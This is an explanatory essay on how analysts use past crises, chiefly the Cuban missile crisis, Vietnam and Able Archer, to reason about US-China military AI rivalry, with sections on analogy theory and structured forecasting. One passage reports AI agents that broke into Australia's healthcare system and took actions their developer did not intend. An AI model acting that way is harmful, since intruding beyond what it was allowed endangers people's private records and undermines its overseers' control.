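# Using past crises to reason about military AI competition between great powers

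## How past crises are used to think about rivalry in military AI

Historical analogy is the use of a past episode to judge a present or future one. Analysts of military AI rely on it heavily, especially when they write about the United States and China. Military AI here means AI used for intelligence, planning, cyber operations, weapons or command, including general-purpose models that governments use for these purposes.

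Many of the analogies come from the nuclear age. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

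Past crises often appear more briefly in the argument, sometimes in half a sentence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider whether a state would launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. They first give several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is still only theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work. States could strike data centres, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Yet they argue that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. They think this especially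 likely if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", a run of rapid advances in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

Each of these doubts is a reason to expect restraint. The main counterweight is the Cuban missile crisis, in which a nuclear-armed government accepted such a risk. Whether that precedent is good evidence about AI depends on how similar the two situations are, and in what respects.

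### Source case, target and mapping

The *source case* is the past episode from which an analyst draws a lesson. The *target* is the situation to which the analyst applies that lesson, here rivalry in military AI. A *mapping* matches each element of the source case with an element of the target.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner explains how such mappings work in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which distinguishes attributes from relations. An attribute describes a single thing, as in LARGE (x), while a relation links two or more things, as in COLLIDE (x, y). When people compare the atom to the solar system, they carry over the relation that planets revolve around the sun and infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus. They don't carry over attributes such as the sun's yellow color. A sunflower looks like the sun but shares none of those relations. Gentner calls this kind of likeness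 a "mere appearance" match, which is sometimes appealing but of little use for explanation.

Some relations fail to carry over too. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Mass belongs to a system in which attraction, mass, distance and orbit constrain one another. If the attraction weakens, for example, the distance grows, other things being equal. Temperature plays no part in that system. People prefer to carry over relations that are connected in this way, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The connection comes from a higher-order relation, such as CAUSE, which links whole statements rather than things.

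Two crises that both involve a new weapon have a surface likeness. If each side in both crises also fears a first strike, they share a structural feature, because that fear gives each side a reason to shoot early, whatever the weapon is.

The argument from Cuba can be laid out in the same way.

| Role | Source case: Cuba, 1962 | Target: rivalry in AI |
|---|---|---|
| State that fears a loss | United States | United States or China |
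| Rival | Soviet Union | The other of the two |
| Feared gain | Nuclear missiles in Cuba | AI that confers a decisive advantage |
| Possible response | Air strikes or a naval quarantine | Cyberattack or strikes on data centres |
| Risk | Nuclear war | Nuclear war |

In Gentner's notation, the relation that links the columns would be CAUSE [FEARS-GAIN (state, rival), RISKS-WAR (state, rival)], meaning that a state risks war because it fears its rival's gain. The prediction about AI rests on that causal claim, which is open to dispute. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* gives a somewhat different account of American thinking in 1962, in which officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as a sanctuary from hostile powers and the missiles sat less than 100 miles from US shores. The precedent keeps its force if fear of losing ground was enough by itself to make the US risk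 war, but loses much of it if the missiles' nearness was the reason, since a data centre deep inside China is not near the US.

Laying out the roles also helps reveal differences. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that once people have aligned two cases, differences between things in the same role tend to "pop out". Here the weak match is in the row for the feared gain. Missiles are plainly weapons, and American intelligence could find them. AI is much harder to count, and much of what a rival does with it looks like ordinary business.

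An analogy can lead to a false conclusion even when the mapping is good. Gentner describes analogy as an inductive process whose inferences are not guaranteed to be true. They must be structurally consistent and must not contradict what is already known about the target, which here is military AI competition. An expert on AI can therefore reject an inference from the Cuban Missile Crisis that contradicts what is known about AI, even if an expert on the crisis supports it.

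Surface resemblance also affects which past cases come to mind. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who gave people scenarios that paralleled the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them for a persuasive analogy. 70 per cent of participants used the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, but only 30 per cent did when the resemblance lay only in the underlying relations. Cases that look alike on the surface are often alike in deeper ways too, and experts retrieve purely relational matches better than novices. The first case an analyst thinks of may therefore still be a good one, but the result is a reason to look for a second.

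The same crisis can support different lessons, depending on which relation an analyst picks out. Rendall and colleagues focus on the willingness to risk war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Brookings focuses on President John F. Kennedy's restraint. Almost all of his advisers recommended air strikes, but he chose a quarantine and quiet diplomacy. An AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have recommended strikes too. In *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Channel 4 News journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026) is mainly concerned with accidents that a rival might mistake for attacks, and with the lack of a hotline to explain them. None of these readings excludes the others.

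Often only part of an analogy holds. Gibbons compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of the leading AI companies. In both cases one person's decision could harm millions, but the harm would come about differently. Nuclear weapons could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released AI model does its damage later, when other people misuse it.

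### The terms of the comparison

A *crisis* is a short period in which governments see a serious threat, believe they have little time to respond and think war has become more likely. A *case study* is a close examination of one episode, usually to find out what caused its outcome. Analysts who argue from past crises rely on the results of case studies, even if they have not done one themselves.

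*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans. The difference matters in arguments about how close AGI is, since a system could meet the first definition years before the second.

AI is also a *general-purpose technology*, meaning that it has wide uses across the economy and society, as electricity does. This makes it harder to describe AI competition as an *arms race*, in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon system. They accept, however, that a wider technology race could contain an arms race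 in military applications. A comparison with the Cold War missile build-up may therefore fit autonomous weapons reasonably well but commercial chatbots badly, even where both run on the same model.

The *balance of power* is the division of military and economic strength between rivals. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than warships and missiles, and existing measures of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence, each conclude that it is ahead, and go to war expecting to win.

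In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. If one country builds an AI-guided missile defence purely to protect its cities, its rival can no longer be sure its own missiles would get through, and may build more. Both can end up worse off even if neither has aggressive plans.

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by making its expected harm to the actor exceed the gain. Between nuclear powers it rests on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons, for instance in submarines, or moving them on mobile launchers. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate and destroy these forces, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. Rendall and colleagues report an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that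 countermeasures could work even against superintelligence. Fearon may be right about the technology, but a government that merely fears losing its deterrent may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

*Signalling* is the use of words and actions to show a rival what a government intends or will not tolerate. Because governments can easily say things they don't mean, rivals look for a *costly signal*, an act whose burdens or risks a state with other intentions would not accept. Sending troops to a border can be a costly signal, as can withdrawing weapons that would be useful in a war.

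### Why turn to history at all

Advanced AI has not yet driven a crisis between great powers. In September 2026, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, still wrote of the first one as yet to come when they discussed communication between Washington and Beijing in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). There is therefore no direct evidence of how the two governments would behave in such a crisis, and nobody can responsibly produce it by experiment.

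Siobhan Kennedy reports that in June 2026 AI agents from the American company OpenAI hacked into Australia's healthcare system and came close to reaching private medical records. OpenAI found out only in August and told the Australian government in September. According to Kennedy, this was the first time AI agents had hacked into a foreign government. The Australian prime minister telephoned the head of OpenAI to complain, who replied that the agents "took actions we did not intend".

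Australia is an ally of the United States and at least had access to the explanation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, raised a harder case with Kennedy, in which an American agent hacks a Chinese website or a Chinese agent hacks an American one. Each government would then need some way to convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. The Australian episode shows that the triggering event can happen, but it provides very little evidence of what two suspicious nuclear powers would do next. Analysts try to fill that gap using the crises of 1962 or 1983.

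Governments are preparing for that situation too. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also draws on precedent, basing its proposal for standing talks partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces already discuss safety at sea. They argue from past experience that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

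Besides studying past crises, researchers can have people or AI systems play out a crisis in a wargame. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which studies how leading AI models reason in simulated nuclear crises, points out that models can play thousands of games and so generate data that would take decades of historical observation. Such data bear on real crises only to the extent that the models reason the way leaders do. Historical cases involve real leaders facing real danger, but there are only a handful of them, and researchers cannot rerun them with one thing changed.

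*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly, but gives three reasons for using nuclear history. The dangers are comparable in scale, the nuclear record is the most extensive one of hostile superpowers building mechanisms to verify agreements and trust each other, and people who work on AI already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The record of verification is the strongest reason. Familiar intuitions make an argument easier to follow, but they don't make it right, and they may be what leads people to rely on surface similarities.

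No nuclear crisis has ended in nuclear war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) counts this as a reason for hope, since the Cold War shows de-escalation succeeding under high pressure. Rendall and colleagues argue that the absence of nuclear war so far has also led states to behave as if deterrence will succeed forever. The same record could have come from a safe system or from a dangerous one and good luck, so counting the crises that ended without nuclear war can't show which it was. That requires studying how each crisis came to end as it did.

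### The main cases and the order of work

Five source cases do most to illustrate the problems of comparison.

- In July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew within weeks into a war among Europe's great powers.
- In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles when in fact the United States led.
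- In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers came close to war before Moscow agreed to remove them.
- In 1963 and 1964 American officials examined plans to attack China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, and did not carry them out.
- In the autumn of 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and some weeks later a NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarmed Soviet leaders who feared it was cover for a real attack.

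The analyst first has to choose among such cases and notice which ones the choice leaves out. The next step is to establish what happened, and Cuba shows how much the conclusions can depend on this. The analyst then compares the past crisis with military AI competition on the points most likely to have driven the outcome: the balance of power and fears of losing it, what each side knew about the other, how the rivals signalled resolve and restraint, how fast decisions came, and who made them. Wargames and AI simulations provide a test from outside the historical record. Finally, the analyst judges whether the cause that produced the outcome in the past crisis would also work in military AI competition, and how confidently to state the lesson.

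## Choosing which past cases to compare

"Will there be an AI arms race?" is hard to answer from history because people use the phrase for several different worries. Some fear that the United States or China will attack the other's data centres, some that armed forces will rush poorly tested software into weapons, and some that the balance of power will slowly shift. These worries have different precedents, so an analyst needs to choose a specific question before collecting cases. The question should name an outcome, the actors and a period, and be specific enough that two people who disagree about the answer could later agree on which of them was right.

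| Question | Some cases worth considering |
|---|---|
| Will the United States or China attack the other's AI data centres before 2035? | American plans against China's nuclear programme, 1963–64; Cuba, 1962; Israel's air strike on an Iraqi reactor, 1981 |
| If an American or Chinese AI system harms the other country by accident before 2030, will the two exchange fire within a month? | The false alarm of 1983; the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999; the collision near Hainan, 2001 |
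| Will either country's armed forces field an AI weapon before 2030 without completing their own required tests? | The Soviet submarine K-19, built in a hurry, whose reactor failed in 1961 |
| Will AI make China militarily stronger than the United States by 2050? | Industrialisation in the nineteenth century; the spread of electricity and engines |

The Cuban missile crisis, the case people mention most, appears only once here. Two less famous episodes may be more useful for the question about accidents. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington blamed faulty maps, but many people in China did not believe it. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the 24 American crew members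 for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a letter of regret. Both episodes involved the same two governments as today's rivalry. After the Belgrade bombing, Washington had to convince Beijing that an attack was a mistake, which Zilan Qian fears it might have to do after an AI incident.

### What leaders use analogies for

Leaders seldom choose their cases this deliberately. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) draws on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study how American officials used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use an analogy to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response. They then use it to predict whether the response will succeed, judge whether it is morally right and identify its dangers.

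There were two competing analogies in 1965. One was the Korean War, in which American-led forces had stopped communist North Korea from conquering the South. The other was Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 siege in which Vietnamese communist forces defeated France and ended its rule in Indochina. The two analogies lead to different answers on all six points.

| Use | Korea, 1950–53 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
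| Define the situation | A communist state is attacking its neighbour | A nationalist movement is fighting foreign control |
| Judge the stakes | Giving way will invite more aggression | A great power can lose more by fighting than by leaving |
| Find a response | Send American forces | Stay out, or negotiate a way out |
| Predict success | Good prospects | Poor prospects against an enemy that avoids open battle |
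| Judge whether it is right | The United States would be defending a victim | Foreign troops would look like a colonial army |
| Identify dangers | China may enter the war | A long war may exhaust support at home |

George Ball, a senior State Department official, was the chief advocate of the French comparison. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2021), he urged President Kennedy to remember Dien Bien Phu and was later the only one of President Johnson's senior advisers to oppose escalation. Ball also attacked the comparison with Korea. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) recounts that in November 1961 he warned the Pentagon's leaders that sending troops would lead to a long conflict "far more serious than Korea". In a memorandum of October 1964, he listed conditions that had been present in Korea but were absent in Vietnam: the United States had a United Nations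 mandate, South Korea had a stable government, and the North had invaded openly with a regular army.

Officials considered Ball's argument. On 30 June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a nine-page memorandum (reproduced in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, 1965) in which he asked whether the French analogy was useful. Bundy stressed that France had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule, whereas the United States had no such aim. The difference was real, but it mattered only if France had lost because of its colonial aims. If France lost because its opponents could choose when to fight, the Americans faced the same problem whatever their motives.

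Ball raised this point three weeks later. According to the State Department's record of the meeting on 21 July, in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, he asked whether the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, might avoid confrontation as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that this was possible but said constant harassment would force them to "fight somewhere". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that nobody knew what tactics the guerrillas would use against 175,000 Americans. The French case had produced a specific prediction, and the president's advisers went ahead even though they could not rule it out.

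Khong's main evidence that Korea shaped the decision to intervene in Vietnam, and did not merely justify it, is the form the intervention took. A general wish to contain communism could have supported almost any form, including a much heavier one. Johnson chose gradually escalating bombing and a large troop deployment, but held back from all-out attacks on the North. The Korean precedent accounts for the force and also for the restraint, because China had entered that war in late 1950 after American troops advanced towards its border. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) agrees that Korea helps to explain both the intervention and the choice of military options, which had seemed to work in Korea but failed in Vietnam.

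Analogies were not the only influence on Johnson. The Foreign Service Journal cites his later remark that losing the Great Society, his programme of social reform, was a terrible thought, but less terrible than being blamed for losing a war to communists. That fear could have pushed him towards war even if nobody had mentioned Korea. It explains less well why he fought the war the way he did, and this is where Khong's account is most persuasive.

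The Korea analogy prevailed partly because Korea looked more like Vietnam on the surface, as another divided Asian country with a communist north next to China. Personal experience mattered too. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been the State Department's senior official for the Far East when the Korean War began, and Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government. Each man chose the war he had been closest to, so Ball may have had the better analogy without having a better method of choosing it.

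### Three errors in choosing cases

*Selection by vividness* means choosing a case because it comes easily to mind. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) observes that officials rarely have time to study history in depth, so a few familiar analogies dominate. The best known is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, though few of the people who invoke it know it in detail. Famous cases are also politically useful. The article cites research in which appeals to historical analogy shifted public opinion on a foreign policy by about 7 per cent, and an audience must recognise a case to be persuaded by it. This may partly explain the Manhattan Project's prominence in speeches about AI.

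Analysts can stop searching too early even when their first choice of case is sensible. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe how American regulators approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. The regulators thought Milford Haven was the most similar site and looked no further. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

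*Selection by outcome* means choosing cases because of how they ended. Suppose there have been fifty rivalries over new weapons. Leaders feared falling behind in forty of them, and four of those forty ended in war. Leaders had no such fear in the other ten, and one of those ended in war. The risk of war is one in ten whether or not leaders were afraid. But an analyst who studies only the five wars will find frightened leaders in four of them and may conclude that fear causes war. More detailed research on those five wars won't correct the mistake, because the evidence against it is in the forty-five rivalries that stayed peaceful.

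The error can also make analogy look more reliable than it is. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) says that the many stories of successful analogies in business may be "visible survivors". Kodak did well by modelling its cameras and film on Gillette's razors and blades, where customers keep coming back for the part that runs out. It then treated digital images as another kind of film and never recovered. Someone collecting examples of successful analogies would probably include the one with Gillette and leave out the one between digital images and film.

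*Omitting crises that did not escalate* is a related error, and it can happen even when nobody is choosing cases by outcome. Historians write less about these crises, and some never get a name. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to challenge France, and the dispute ended in a territorial bargain. During the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, the great powers negotiated in London and stayed out of the fighting. Europe already had much the same alliances and military competition as in July 1914. Anyone who blames these for the First World War has to explain why they did not cause it earlier. One answer is that the earlier crises made the last one more dangerous, because governments that had recently backed down did not want to do so again. If so, an analyst shouldn't count the crises as separate pieces of evidence.

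Secrecy hides other cases. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 became public only in the 1990s, so a scholar who listed nuclear crises in 1985 would have missed it. AI incidents may be just as hard to count. OpenAI discovered its agents' intrusion into Australia's healthcare system about two months after it happened, and governments have reasons to keep quiet about intrusions into military networks.

Choosing cases by how they began partly corrects all three errors. For the question about data centres, an analyst could first list every occasion on which a nuclear power learned that a rival was about to gain a major new weapon, and only then look up what happened. The list would include obscure episodes as well as Cuba, and the analyst would need it to begin calculating how often such situations lead to an attack.

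### Whether AI competition is an arms race at all

Before listing how past arms races began, an analyst has to know what counts as one. Political scientists usually reserve the term for a mutual build-up that is unusually fast. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that countries are competing over military AI but that the competition does not meet this traditional definition. He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, more like electricity, the internal combustion engine or computer networks than a missile or a tank.

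James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, also objects that AI competition is harder to measure than earlier arms races. In the naval competition of the late nineteenth century, the rearmament of the 1930s and the nuclear build-up, people could see who was ahead by counting battleships, bombs or missiles. With AI, a selective reader can find measures to support almost any claim about who is ahead. Lewis also points out that most of the competitors in AI are private companies pursuing profit.

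Counting missiles did not stop Americans from believing in a missile gap that did not exist, so earlier races differ less from AI competition than Lewis suggests. His claim that AI is "a software tool and not easily made lethal" is also weaker than it seems, because in cyber operations the software is itself the weapon, and a drone that picks its own targets is a weapon whatever else its software could do. But Lewis is right about companies. An AI company would go on improving its models even if both governments lost interest, whereas a Soviet missile factory built missiles because the government ordered them.

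People who speak of an AI arms race often mean only the military uses of AI. Scharre quotes a 2015 open letter from prominent AI and robotics researchers, who warned that a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. He also quotes Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, who warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". The scholars in Hatz's review likewise apply the label only to military applications. Scharre could accept much of this, since he objects to applying the label to the entire competition. He also warns that the mere belief in a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

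The two views nevertheless point to different cases. If AI is like electricity, the relevant history is how countries adopted new technologies. Scharre describes how Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7 per cent. Between 1790 and 1900, Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent, while China's fell from about a third to 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Cases like these are good evidence about which countries gain power over several decades. They provide almost no evidence about what a president would do within a week of discovering a rival's breakthrough, so the analyst also needs to study crises.

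The internal combustion engine belongs on both lists. It was a general-purpose technology that drove tractors and delivery vans, but it also drove the tanks and bombers that states built in growing numbers during the rearmament of the 1930s. Scharre is right that nobody would call the spread of the engine an arms race, but there was an arms race in machines that depended on it. An analyst would need to study both the civilian and military uses, because the weapons were the most dangerous part and the car industry made it possible to build so many tanks.

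OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different comparison, suggesting that the closest historical match "may be" the early years of the Cold War. Many powerful technologies appeared in those years and forced governments to rethink how to keep the peace. That effort took decades of work, new academic disciplines and close cooperation between politicians and technical experts, as well as some frightening near misses and a good deal of luck. The paper also mentions the marine chronometer, which sailors needed for commercial navigation and which allowed European navies to reach countries that had once been safe from them.

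One of their examples shows why comparing AI with missiles or electricity alone may not be enough. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Submarines that the United States is building now, and expects to use for decades, might no longer be able to hide. A general-purpose technology would then have upset the nuclear balance without anyone building a new class of weapon. The early Cold War is a reasonable place to look for cases in which governments faced several such changes at once.

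The early Cold War is too broad to use as a single case. It includes the Berlin blockade, the Korean War and the missile gap, which ended so differently that an analyst could use the period to argue for either firmness or caution. The comparison also implies that technical experts have an important part in keeping the peace, which is a convenient conclusion for a company that employs them. The conclusion may still be right, but its convenience is a reason to ask which episode is supposed to resemble which situation in AI.

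### A procedure for using several analogies

Green and Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, designed a five-step procedure to stop people from settling on one convenient analogy. They call it structured analogies.

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts whose biases oppose each other. If possible, it includes a list of possible outcomes.
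2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each analogy and the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the possible outcomes the analogy's own outcome matches.
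5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated most similar.

In the last step, a rule determines the forecast, so the expert can't override it. An expert might rate the Cuban missile crisis 8 out of 10 for similarity and match it to "the two sides negotiate", but then predict war because of a feeling about today's leaders. Under the rule, the forecast would still be negotiation.

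To test the procedure, Green and Armstrong gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked what the parties had decided. Some experts used unaided judgment and others used structured analogies. The figures below are the percentages of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. "Chance" is the score expected from guessing at random among the listed outcomes.

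| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| Manufacturer's deal with a supermarket | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
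| Two countries' dispute over water | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

The published version, Green and Armstrong (2007), reports the same main results. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while experts using structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. General experience of conflict did not help, as people with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than people with less.

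Forecasts were right 38 per cent of the time when the expert had recalled one analogy and 56 per cent when the expert had recalled two or more. Recalling more analogies seems to help mainly by making a good match more likely. It is still better not to forecast the most common outcome among all the analogies, because that was right only 40 per cent of the time. Using the fixed rule also helped. In 22 cases experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25 per cent of those predictions were right, compared with 45 per cent when Green and Armstrong applied the rule to the same experts' answers.

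Eight conflicts are enough to suggest that the method is worth using. It did better in seven of them, and if it had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. But the average gain depends heavily on two conflicts, the players' pay demand and the water dispute. Without them, it falls from about 14 percentage points to less than 5.

The comparison between experts is also imperfect because Green and Armstrong did not assign people to the methods at random, and they counted the 44 forecasts from people who could think of no analogy as unaided judgment. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the people rather than the procedure, since someone who can recall a similar conflict may know more about conflicts of that kind. However, the people who could think of no analogy did slightly better than those who were not asked to look for one, so mixing the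 two groups did not make unaided judgment look worse.

There is even less evidence for great-power rivalry. The water dispute was the only conflict between states, and it involved neighbours, one of which was threatening to bomb the other's dam. The 92 per cent for that case comes from 12 forecasts, 11 of which were correct. The experts also chose from a list of three to six outcomes, but in a real crisis the most important possibility may be one nobody has listed.

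Analysts of AI should be more reluctant to borrow the 60 per cent figure than any of the others. It rests on 23 forecasts and applies only to those based on direct experience, which Green and Armstrong defined as the expert's own or that of someone close, such as a spouse. Few people still alive took part in the decisions of 1962. Almost everyone who argues from the Cuban missile crisis knows it from books and documents, and forecasts based on such second-hand accounts were right 37 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for those based on direct experience. Green had earlier tested another alternative to unaided judgment, in which people act out the roles of the parties.

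### Finding candidates and matching them

The procedure works only if a good analogy gets onto the list and the expert then recognises it. Sen and colleagues studied these two abilities separately. *Retrieval* means bringing possible analogies to mind, and *matching* means comparing them and picking the one whose causes fit the problem best. Their example is a company that plans to rent out drones by the hour instead of selling them. The better match is a less famous case, Rolls-Royce, which charges airlines for each hour its jet engines run and remains responsible for maintaining them. Razors and blades are the more obvious comparison, because both businesses involve a durable product and repeated payments, but a razor company earns its money from the blades, while the drone company would have to pay for spare parts itself.

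In the experiment, 199 business-school students and eight AI language models each read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions. The other, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen. Participants then tried to solve business problems that each had the same structure as one of the stories. A problem about supplying a factory required splitting up the deliveries, as the doctor had split the beam. A problem about a staff training trial required noticing survivorship bias. Some participants received a hint that one of the stories might help.

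The researchers measured *recall*, how often people used the right story when there was one, and *precision*, how often the stories they used were right. Without a hint, only three of the 48 students whose problem the tumour story could solve said they had used it, a recall of 6 per cent. Four others used it for the wrong problem, so precision was three out of seven. With a hint, precision rose to between 70 and 75 per cent, but recall was still only 20 to 40 per cent. The students mostly failed by overlooking a useful analogy, and seldom by applying a bad one.

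The AI models made the opposite mistake. After a hint, their recall was close to perfect, but they often used the wrong story too. Models that reason step by step before answering made the most interesting errors. They repeatedly interpreted the splitting of the beam to mean that a single approach doesn't suit everyone, and so recommended separate training for each department. This argument is coherent but has nothing to do with what was wrong with the trial. An analyst who asks an AI system for precedents could get a long list with a convincing explanation for every case, including the ones that don't fit.

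The models in the study included GPT-4 and o3-mini, which much stronger systems have since replaced, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Sen and colleagues found that the reasoning models were already approaching human precision when given a hint. The result for people will probably stay relevant for longer, though it comes from students working for a few minutes on invented business problems. It also relies on the students' own reports of which stories they used, and some may have used one without realising it. Choosing a historical comparison is harder in one respect, because the researchers had decided in advance which story was right, and nobody can do that when comparing the Cuban missile crisis with AI competition.

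If people mostly overlook good analogies, it makes sense to collect candidates before judging them. An analyst could ask historians of different periods and an AI system for suggestions, and accept weak ones at that stage. The analyst would then test each one by asking, as The Strategist recommends, what new evidence would make the analogy implausible. For Cuba, that would be evidence about what Kennedy and his advisers actually feared.

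## Establishing what happened: the Cuban missile crisis as the worked case

Some of that evidence is on tape, because Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings. On 16 October 1962, the first day of the crisis, Robert McNamara told the other advisers that he thought the Soviet missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow against such missiles in September, and he remarked that he should have said he didn't care. He seems to have worried about the consequences of letting the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ignore a public warning at least as much as about the missiles themselves.

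For about twenty years historians had no access to these conversations. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how Khrushchev's memoirs gave a first, self-serving view of Soviet politics, transcripts of the tapes began to appear in the 1980s, and the last batch came out in 2004. An analyst who drew lessons from the crisis in 1975 was therefore relying on a different account of it from the one available now.

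### Methods for examining a case

In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, the Harvard historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed some quick exercises for officials who are tempted to act on an analogy. As Donato explains in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), officials first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they merely presume. An adviser who did this on 22 October 1962 might have written:

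| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs show missile sites in Cuba | Whether the missiles' nuclear warheads have arrived | The Soviet force on the island is small |
| Soviet officials denied sending such missiles | Why Khrushchev sent them | It has no short-range nuclear weapons |
| The president warned against them in public | How soon they could fire | American forces will do only what Washington intends |

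All three presumptions were wrong. Writing them down might have prompted someone to check them, but the exercise can't help with a danger nobody has thought of. The nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines, for example, would not have appeared in any column.

Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink* uses Soviet files, some released in 2022, to show that Khrushchev expected palm trees to hide the missiles. Soviet officers who flew over the sites in July found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart. They reported this to their superiors, but the information apparently never reached Khrushchev.

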